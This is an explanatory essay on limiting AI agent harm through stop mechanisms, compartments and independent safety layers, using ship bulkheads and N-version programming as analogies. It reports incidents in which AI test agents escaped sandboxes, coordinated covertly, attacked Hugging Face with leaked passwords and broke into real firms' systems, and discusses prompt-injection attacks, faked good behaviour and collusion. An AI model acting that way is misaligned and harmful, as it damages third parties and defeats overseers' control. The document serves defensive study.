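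Attackers can target any means of stopping a system. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. An agent can also obey an impostor. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants agents' operators to verify who is giving a stop command. This gives up some of the advantage of the detonator, which almost anyone nearby could use. For physical equipment, Perez would keep that advantage by requiring a manual control that anyone present can use. A child could then turn off an oven that an agent had let overheat.

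The most contentious proposal would give a public agency emergency power to order cloud companies, model hosts and similar firms to interrupt a particular AI agent's activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would give its reasons in each order and state the conditions for resuming. Orders would expire after a short time, and those affected could ask for a prompt review. These limits address much of what was wrong with the June directive.

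They don't solve the problem of precision. Anthropic runs its own models and still could not separate foreign users from American ones. A cloud company knows much less about what its customers' programs are doing, so it might have to shut down a hospital's system along with the dangerous agent. The harm from such mistakes can outlast the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An emergency power over cloud companies would also not stop a downloaded model running on someone's own computer.

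Perez mentions a possible answer to that last problem, which is to build processors that run only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. Without a renewal they would stop, as a driver did after a detonator if no further signal came. But a driver who stopped unnecessarily lost only a few minutes, whereas a missed renewal could switch off thousands of computers doing useful work. Whoever controlled the renewals would also have enormous power over everyone else.

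Perez would also give outsiders more of the evidence. At present, a company that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider before it tells the authorities. Perez would require it to tell both at once, and would give independent evaluators a legal right to inspect models. Developers will object that inspectors could leak their secrets. That risk is real, but without access a regulator has to rely on the firm that profits from keeping the system running.

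The remaining proposals assume that some stops will fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI, and institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent can reach them. Some actions would take effect only after a delay. For example, a bank would hold a transfer for a while, or a deleted file would stay recoverable. These measures look the most promising, because they help even when nobody knows which firm should act or whether the agent will obey. But delaying an urgent payment may itself do harm, and a delay is useful only if somebody checks the waiting actions before it ends.

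## Watertight bulkheads: limiting how far damage spreads

Like the last of Perez's proposals, bulkheads are meant for the moment when other safeguards have already failed.

### What a bulkhead has to withstand

A bulkhead may stay dry for decades and then have to hold back seawater on one side. Water pressure increases with depth, so the total force on the bulkhead grows with the square of the water's depth. Seawater five metres deep exerts a force of about 250 tonnes on a bulkhead 20 metres wide, and at ten metres deep the force is about 1,000 tonnes.

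Bulkheads also have to be tall enough. A flooded compartment pulls its end of the ship down, which brings the sea closer to the top of the next bulkhead. If the water gets over the top, it fills the next compartment and pulls the ship down further.

Adding bulkheads makes the compartments smaller, so each one takes in less water. But bulkheads break up holds and engine rooms, add weight, and need a seal wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Lengthwise bulkheads can make flooding more dangerous, because they can keep the water on one side and make the ship lean. The *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915, had coal bunkers along its sides and leaned so far that the crew could not launch many of the lifeboats.

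The crew have to move between compartments. Climbing the stairs over each bulkhead would take too long in the engine spaces, so builders cut doors low in the bulkheads. Someone then has to shut every door in time, and crews tend to leave open the doors they use all day. A powered door strong enough to close against rushing water can also crush a person.

Water can get past a bulkhead through openings other than doors. The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* had plenty of bulkheads, but it sank after hitting a tanker in 2018. Water spread from one compartment to another through the hollow propeller shafts, then reached the engine rooms through the seals where the shafts crossed the bulkheads.

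### The *Titanic*, compartment by compartment

The *Titanic* had 15 bulkheads and 16 compartments. It could stay afloat with water flooding any two neighbouring compartments or the first four at the bow.

At 11.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912 an iceberg opened the ship's right side along about 300 feet, roughly ten feet above the keel. The British inquiry under Lord Mersey pieced together the flooding from survivors' evidence:

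| Compartment, from the bow | What happened |
|---|---|
| Forepeak | The tank at the bottom flooded; the space above it filled about an hour later, from the top |
| Hold 1 | 7 feet of water after ten minutes |
| Hold 2 | Water rushing into a passage after five minutes; above E deck after about 40 |
| Hold 3 | Mail room, 24 feet above the keel, afloat after about 20 minutes |
| Boiler room 6 | Water poured in at once; 8 feet deep after ten minutes |
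| Boiler room 5 | A jet like that from a fire hose, through damage two feet past the bulkhead; a sudden rush of water later drove the men out |
| Boiler room 4 | No sign of damage at first; water coming up through the floor after an hour and 40 minutes |

The officers on the bridge had shut the doors between the boiler rooms almost immediately. But the bulkheads near the middle of the ship reached only to E deck, which at its lowest point was about 11 feet above the normal waterline. So many forward compartments were open to the sea that the bow sank until water could pass over the bulkheads. The ship went down at 2.20 a.m., and about 1,500 people died.

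Edward Wilding, a naval architect at the shipbuilder, calculated from the speed of flooding that the holes had a combined area of about 12 square feet, less than an ordinary front door. One hole of that size in one compartment would not have sunk the ship, but the damage was fatal because it crossed so many bulkheads. The owners later took the *Titanic*'s sister ship, the *Olympic*, out of service, raised several of its bulkheads and added an inner skin along the boiler and engine rooms.

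### Survival on average

Modern rules under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, ask how likely a ship is to survive a collision. The designer lists damage cases, each consisting of a compartment or a group of neighbouring compartments that a collision might flood. Each case has a probability p, based on records of past collisions, and a survival chance s, which depends on how the flooded ship would float and how far it would lean. Multiplying p by s for each case and adding the results gives the attained index, A:

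A = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The design passes if A is at least as large as a required index, R. Suppose a ship has only three damage cases:

| Damage case | Probability p | Survival chance s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compartment | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two compartments | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Three compartments | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attained index A | | | 0.81 |

This ship would survive about four collisions in five. Whether that is enough depends on what it carries. For a cargo ship 200 metres long, R is about 0.64, so the design would pass. For a new passenger ship with 3,000 people on board, R is about 0.88, and it would fail. (The real calculation also averages over three loading conditions.)

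If an opponent chooses where to make the hole, they will pick the third case every time, and the ship's chance of survival falls from 0.81 to 0. Even if only one collision in ten is deliberate, the overall chance falls to about 0.73.

An opponent also changes which improvements are worth making. Raising the survival chance in the second case from 0.7 to 1 would lift A to 0.90, while raising it in the third case from 0 to 0.5 would lift A only to 0.86. A designer concerned with accidents would therefore choose the first improvement. But an opponent would choose to cause the third case, so only the second improvement would help, by giving the ship an even chance of surviving. SOLAS partly allows for bad cases by also requiring passenger ships to survive specified damage, whatever their average.

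### Compartments in software

An online shop that runs several AI agents can divide its systems in at least four ways. It can give each agent its own credentials, so that a thief who steals the support agent's password cannot use it to change prices. It can put the agents on separate networks, so that a program on one machine cannot send messages to another. It can set a separate limit on each agent's spending, memory or requests per minute. And it can keep backups where no agent's credentials work.

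Backups are easy to get wrong because they can look separate from the live data when they are not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the recovery data. Jarmak notes that a warning in the agent's prompt would not have helped, because it would not have removed any of the agent's powers.

The best measurement of separate budgets comes from *Compound AI System Reliability*, by Paul and Nandy. The paper covers 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In eight of ten incidents that began with a timeout, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60–80% within minutes, because requests waiting for the tool used up memory that everything else needed.

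To test remedies, Paul and Nandy built a question-answering system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that runs tools. They defined 23 faults, one for each kind of failure in their collection, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy. Giving every component its own memory, connections and request allowance cut the average share of simultaneous requests that a fault affected from 78% to 28%. Peak memory use rose by 18% because components could no longer use each other's spare memory.

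The 78% and 28% come from this test system, not from the 150 incidents. The system was small and had no real customers, and larger systems may behave differently. The 28% is also an average over faults that the researchers chose, so it has the same weakness as the attained index. An attacker who knew the system would pick whichever fault spread furthest.

Separate budgets also do little to stop a wrong answer from spreading. If the document search returns the wrong refund policy, the language model will read it through the normal connection and use it, however much memory each component has. In software, much of the damage spreads through connections that the system needs in order to work.

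### Closing the doors after an alarm

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) deals with bad information that other agents have already read. By then, stopping the agent that produced it is too late to stop it spreading, and stopping every agent throws away good work. The system records which agent read what. After an alert, it traces the bad information to the agents and actions it has reached, and blocks them.

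In one experiment, a planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users. By then, in a typical run, 15 of 81 tasks depended on the bad entry and seven wrong commands had gone to a desk lamp. Rejecting the schedule at its source let another 13 wrong commands through. Blocking all device commands stopped those 13 but also disabled an automation agent that had never read the schedule. Airlock blocked all 13 and left the automation agent working.

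Airlock has two settings. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent, which in this experiment silenced the assistant. The more selective setting withdrew only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp. The assistant kept answering questions, but about 33 of its answers relied on the corrupted schedule. The selective setting may be acceptable when a wrong answer is a nuisance and only a wrong action is dangerous, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant that gives medical advice.

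The researchers also compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent did so in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk. Airlock also did so in all 42, and in the median run it saved 83% of that work under full quarantine and all of it under the selective setting. In a separate trial with real lamps and six combinations of language models, no wrong command took effect after the alert.

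These results depend on the assumptions that the alert identifies the true source, that every message and action passes through Airlock's software, and that the faulty agents are not trying to evade it. In the main comparisons, the experimenters supplied a correct alert. Airlock also can't stop actions that take effect before its blocks are in place. In a test with 63 agents, records reached the central controller up to 91 seconds late, and Airlock prevented all further harm in only one of 22 runs. Zhan and colleagues put the limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three machines.

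### A bound on each agent's reach

A different approach sets limits before anything goes wrong. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) considers an agent that hands part of its job to a second agent, which may hand part of it to a third. Each delegated agent receives only permissions that the agent above it already has, and a damage budget no larger than that agent's.

The person setting up the system scores each resource from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and enough budget left:

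reach = permitted resources whose score ≤ budget ceiling − budget already used

Suppose the shop scores its mailing list at 0.1, its order records at 0.4 and its payment system at 0.8. The main agent has permission for all three and has used 0.3 of its budget of 1. With 0.7 left, it can reach the mailing list and the order records but no longer the payment system. It gives a second agent permission for the mailing list and the order records, with a ceiling of 0.6. The 0.3 already used counts against that ceiling, so the second agent has 0.3 left and can reach only the mailing list.

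Muruaga proves that, under these rules, an agent's reach always lies within that of the agent above it. Permissions and the remaining budget can only shrink. New agents must inherit the used budget, because if each started with a full one, the main agent could get back into the payment system by creating a helper. The proof also requires that every agent use the same scores and that no agent control the software that enforces the limits.

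The theorem offers limited protection because it allows the reach to stay the same at every step, so a long chain of agents may have no effective bulkhead. It also doesn't show that the first agent's reach was sensible. If the shop gives the main agent access to everything, the theorem allows its helpers to have access to everything too.

The same system forbids dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. To test it, Muruaga inserted attackers' commands directly into an agent's work, as though someone had taken over its model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the system stopped every attempt to send data or money out. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4% for attempts to delete things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to tamper with records.

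This protection depends heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. On another set of attacks, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate for stealing data from zero to 39.9%. An attacker could also read the data in one session and send it in the next, because the system keeps no history between sessions. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points even when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody did.

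### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents still needed software packages, so the company ran an internal package store that all the sandboxes could reach. Many of them used the same login.

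In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer. By the end of May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator control of the store. On 27 June staff traced some odd network activity to a security test, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.

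The store collapsed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names. They had also found another way through the store to the internet.

Staff of METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

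The attack began with Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally left in public. One agent found 14 and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such passwords, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of the worker programs on its servers and download four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker program to having administrator access in several groups of machines. At least one internal barrier held. An agent with temporary credentials for a single machine could read that machine's details, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its wider requests.

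OpenAI had put barriers between the sandboxes and the internet, and between the sandboxes themselves. The package store crossed all of these barriers, much as the frigate's propeller shafts passed through its bulkheads. The agents got packages from the store, but they also used it to reach one another and the internet. Rebuilding the store removed some of the flaws they had used, but it still crossed the same barriers.

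OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment and cut outbound connections. It now requires high-risk work to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines. The company says it designed this arrangement assuming that attackers may take over any single part. This looks like the right lesson from the incident, but the second set of limits will help only if no shared service runs through it.

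Zhan and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the damage Airlock is meant to contain. Airlock could have traced the messages only if it had recorded everything the agents read from the store. The agents were also looking for ways around their limits, which Airlock's designers assume will not happen.

### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until the review in July.

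In one incident, a model was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real company's website. The model could not reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, including customers' data. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses before breaking into one company's application.

The remaining incident spread furthest from its starting point. A model published a malicious software package on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model collected the firm's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the firm existed when it published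 the package.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July, the company had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but by September it thought the models had also behaved recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It still believed that cutting the environments off from the internet, as planned, would have prevented all four incidents.

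OpenAI's agents broke out of their compartment through a service that was supposed to be there, whereas Anthropic's models left theirs through an internet connection that everyone believed was shut off. Anthropic's failure was probably easier to prevent. Before each test, a small program inside the environment could try to reach several outside addresses and cancel the run if any responded. This check would not find every route out, but it should catch an ordinary internet connection.

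In a third kind of case, no wall failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions. The testers would have needed limits on what the model could do online, since checking the walls would not have helped.

### Copies and openings

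Flooding moves water from the sea into a compartment, and a pump can send it back. But when an agent copies a password, the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. Closing the opening afterwards does not recover the copy, and deleting one copy does not delete any others.

The OpenAI incident shows how long a copy can remain dangerous. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different model found a secret signing key in a readable part of the package store, where earlier agents had left it. With the key they could make new administrator passes without repeating the original break-in. Cancelling the earlier passes would not have stopped them, so OpenAI would have had to replace the key.

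The closest equivalent to pumping out water is therefore to make the stolen copy useless. A company can change a stolen password, or issue passwords that expire within an hour. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it. But this doesn't work for information that can't be replaced, such as a customer's medical history.

A ship can sail with many of its watertight doors shut, but a useful agent needs openings all the time. An agent that handles refunds has to read orders, move money and write to customers, and an attacker who takes it over can do all three. In Muruaga's main test, 18 of the 609 attacks still succeeded, and in 14 of those the harmful action was the same type as the agent's assigned work. For example, an agent allowed to add meetings to a calendar can also add a false one.

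The shop can narrow the openings by letting the agent email only the address on the order and refund only the amount paid, to the card used for the purchase. An attacker could still refund the wrong customers, but could not send the money to a new account. Muruaga's system doesn't check these details, so the shop would have to write the rules itself for each kind of action.

A test laboratory could similarly copy approved packages into each sandbox before the agent starts, instead of connecting all the sandboxes to one store. The agents would then have no shared place to leave notes. The laboratory would need more storage, though, and an agent that needed an unexpected package would have to do without it or wait for someone to add it.

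## Whether several layers fail independently

OpenAI put several barriers around its agents, but they all shared one package store, so they failed together. Simple arithmetic shows how much protection a shared weakness like this can remove.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a shop has four safeguards against wrong refunds by its AI agent: a filter on incoming messages, the agent's training, a second model that reviews each payment, and an employee who approves it. Each misses one wrong refund in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss the same refund is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

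Now suppose that some causes defeat every safeguard at once. A good forgery of a receipt, for example, might fool the filter, both models and the employee. Let p be the chance that one layer fails, n the number of layers, and b the share of each layer's failures that come from common causes. The chance that all the layers fail is then roughly

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

Here bp is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the rest is the chance that every layer fails for its own reason. With p = 0.1, n = 4 and b = 10%, bp is 0.01 and the rest is 0.00007. The total is about 1 in 100, so a common-cause share of 10% makes the four safeguards about a hundred times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

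| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Extra layers barely help after the third because they reduce only the chance of every layer failing separately, which is already tiny, and don't protect against the forged receipt. But a fifth layer that shared no weakness with the other four would cut the risk to about 1 in 1,000. Even if it failed half the time, it would still halve the risk. The shop should therefore add a mediocre safeguard of a new kind rather than an excellent one of a kind it already has.

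Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace this model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. Engineers usually write b as β and estimate it with a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5–5% for the units that make decisions and 1–10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary.

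The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer, when a real one might defeat three out of four. For AI safeguards, any value of b is a guess. If the AI model that reviews the payments is a copy of the one that makes them, 10% is probably too low.

### How transport keeps layers apart

Common-cause failures need a root cause and something that exposes several layers to it, which Rausand and Lundteigen call a coupling factor. For example, two pressure sensors may share one connection to a pipe. If solids plug the connection, both sensors miss a rise in pressure. Filtering out the solids would deal with the root cause, while giving each sensor its own connection would remove the coupling. Transport engineers often remove couplings by using different physical principles, suppliers or people.

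In air traffic control, the controller's screen and the collision-avoidance system both depend on the height that an aircraft's altimeter reports, so a faulty altimeter can mislead both. A pilot looking out of the window can see other aircraft without that reading, which is one reason to keep visual lookout even though it is a weak layer.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a railway system around Gothenburg in which two programs, developed separately by different programmers, controlled the signals and points. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

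In shipbuilding, surveyors from a classification society, which is separate from the shipyard, check a hull's design and construction, so the yard's engineers aren't the only ones looking for their own mistakes.

Separate components protect best against wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare hardware is so useful because parts wear out independently, but that the same reasoning does not immediately apply to design faults in software. A spare copy of a faulty program fails on the same input as the original, so software engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

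### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, that answer can be reliable even when each version is fairly unreliable. For this reason, someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

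In a test of this assumption published in 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted program.

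The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had caused the most difficulty, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Keeping the students apart had stopped them copying each other's mistakes, but they could still go wrong on the same hard parts of the problem.

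Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however favourable, can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testing one copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

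### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents can now write many versions of a program more cheaply than separate teams can. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

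Like the students' programs, these did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is very large, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two.

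Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

Voting can reduce failures even when programs share faults, because it removes the mistakes that only one program makes. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Any trio with at least two of those 18 would fail on them too. A random program would have a 38% chance of containing the shared fault, and a random trio would have a 31% chance of failing because of it. On this reading, voting cut the shared failures only from about 157 per program to 131 per trio, but it removed nearly all of the other 230 failures per program.

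Most of those other failures came from one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the original average of 387. The gain from voting is therefore real but somewhat overstated. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex, so a buyer who could identify those programs would not need a vote.

The Gothenburg railway instead treated disagreement as a reason to stop. With the same pattern of failures, both programs would have the shared fault in only about 14% of pairs. Every other pair would either be right on those 419 inputs or disagree and stop. A shop could similarly hold a refund whenever two models disagree about it. Where a safe state exists, stopping on disagreement is safer than voting, but it causes more delays.

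Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), using twelve AI models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a majority vote of three and 0.91 for a majority vote of five. The gain would have been more than twice as large if the programs had failed independently.

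Mixing models helped most. Groups of three from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt barely helped. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup would be most useful.

Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On a problem about whether values in a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall properties, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values lay.

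No mixture did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, but one of its members reached 0.98 alone. The researchers used contest problems and left out the largest models, so the figures may not apply to today's best systems. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous specification. Specifications for ordinary business software are usually less clear than those for contest problems, so shared failures could be more common there.

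### When similar models build, defend and test

Companies now use AI to write software, to monitor and protect it, and to attack it in tests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that models in these roles may share training data, parent models and tools, so the models that protect and test the software may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it.

Suppose a builder works on 100 tasks, of which ten are hard, and leaves a flaw in five of the hard ones. A tester misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 80% in hard ones, an average of 17% across all 100. If the builder and tester failed independently, 17% of the five flaws, or 0.85, would escape. But every flaw is in a hard task, where the tester misses 80%, so four escape.

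In general, if x is a task, b(x) the chance that the builder leaves a flaw in it, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses such a flaw, then

chance of escape = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance measures how much the two tend to have trouble with the same tasks. This b is not the common-cause share. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by planting flaws from another source and comparing the tester's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. A ratio of 1 between the two rates would indicate independence. In the example, the ratio is 80% divided by 17%, or about 4.7.

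A company can learn more from a test of this kind than from its suppliers' names. Under a common standard for checking software, the checkers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Two firms can meet this standard while using the same AI model. Even models from different firms have often been trained on much the same public code.

Findings differ on whether better models will fail more independently. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues in which more capable models made more similar mistakes, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger of their twelve models had more distinctive failures. The two groups measured different things, so neither result settles how the newest models will behave as builder and tester.

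Ghanem doesn't conclude that a person must check everything. In the final of a 2025 US government contest, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real software. Tools that don't learn from examples can also provide independent checks. For instance, a program that detects illegal use of memory doesn't rely on what a language model has learned about how normal code looks. But it can't detect that the specification lets an agent refund the wrong customer.

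Ghanem leaves three functions to people: deciding what the software should do, answering for the result, and being able to stop it. Human checks don't automatically fail independently of the software either. In one experiment Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

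The evidence that a builder, a defender and a breaker all fail together is still indirect. The coding experiments compared programs that do the same job, whereas these three do different jobs. Ghanem calls this central claim a hypothesis and describes how to test it.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The methods that developers use to make a model safe in the first place may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven of them:

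- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find internal activity linked to, say, dishonesty and change it.
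- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a task among weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the combined result.

Dung and Mai then ask which of seven general conditions could defeat each technique. Their table gives these answers:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
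| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
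| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and human feedback has five of those. A developer who used all three as layers would still have little protection against, for example, a model that fakes good behaviour.

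Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because they share only one weakness in the table, which is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. But they know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and nobody knows whether the two techniques are compatible.

We can't get a value for b from the table, because it marks where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing without estimating that chance or how often two techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten techniques each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together.

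Some of the table's entries are also doubtful. It lists iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only a sample of techniques. It leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising layers because these work so differently from training.

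### What "guardrail" leaves out

People often call all such measures guardrails. In the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), safety researchers ask whether this idea is too simple and look to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control the risks of AI, especially general-purpose AI.

A guardrail on a mountain road acts only after a driver has lost control, and it doesn't make the road less steep. Safety engineers often follow a hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they replace it with something less dangerous, then put physical or technical barriers around it. They rely on instructions and training only after that, and on protective equipment as the last resort.

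The shop could remove the hazard of wrong refunds by letting its agent draft refunds without access to payments. It could reduce the hazard by letting the agent issue only store credit, which the shop can cancel. It could put a technical limit in the payment software so that no refund exceeds the price paid. The instructions in the agent's prompt and the employee's training rank below these measures. A company that calls all five measures "guardrails" might choose the prompt because it is the cheapest.

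The hierarchy also helps layers fail independently. Filters, instructions and reviewers all depend on something recognising that a refund is wrong, so a convincing forged receipt may get past all three. An agent without access to payments can't pay the forger, even if it accepts the receipt as real.

But removing a hazard often means giving up something useful. The shop bought the agent so that its employees wouldn't have to handle refunds. The conflict is worse for a general-purpose model, because the knowledge that lets it fix a flaw in a program may also let it exploit one.

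### Layers against an intelligent attacker

The arithmetic so far treats failures as chance events, but an attacker can look for a way through. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), an essay on an online forum, argues that a capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For instance, ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs won't stop a government's hackers who know of unpatched flaws. One strong layer would then be better than several weak ones.

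Suppose nine amateurs and one expert try to cheat the shop, and each of its four safeguards stops every amateur but not the expert. Each safeguard fails one time in ten, and all four fail together just as often, because the expert's skill is a common cause of failure. If the expert publishes the method, the amateurs will get through as well. The failure rate from past attempts is then a poor guide to future ones, just as a ship's attained index is a poor guide to the outcome of a deliberate attack.

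OscarD adds that extra layers make a system harder to understand and can introduce new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's package store was meant to let its agents work without a direct internet connection, but it became a vulnerability itself.

A layer that the attacker can pass may still cause delay or raise an alarm, as OscarD acknowledges. If each of the shop's four safeguards had an independent one-in-five chance of alerting somebody, the expert would get past all of them unnoticed 41% of the time. An alert helps only if somebody responds before the money is gone.

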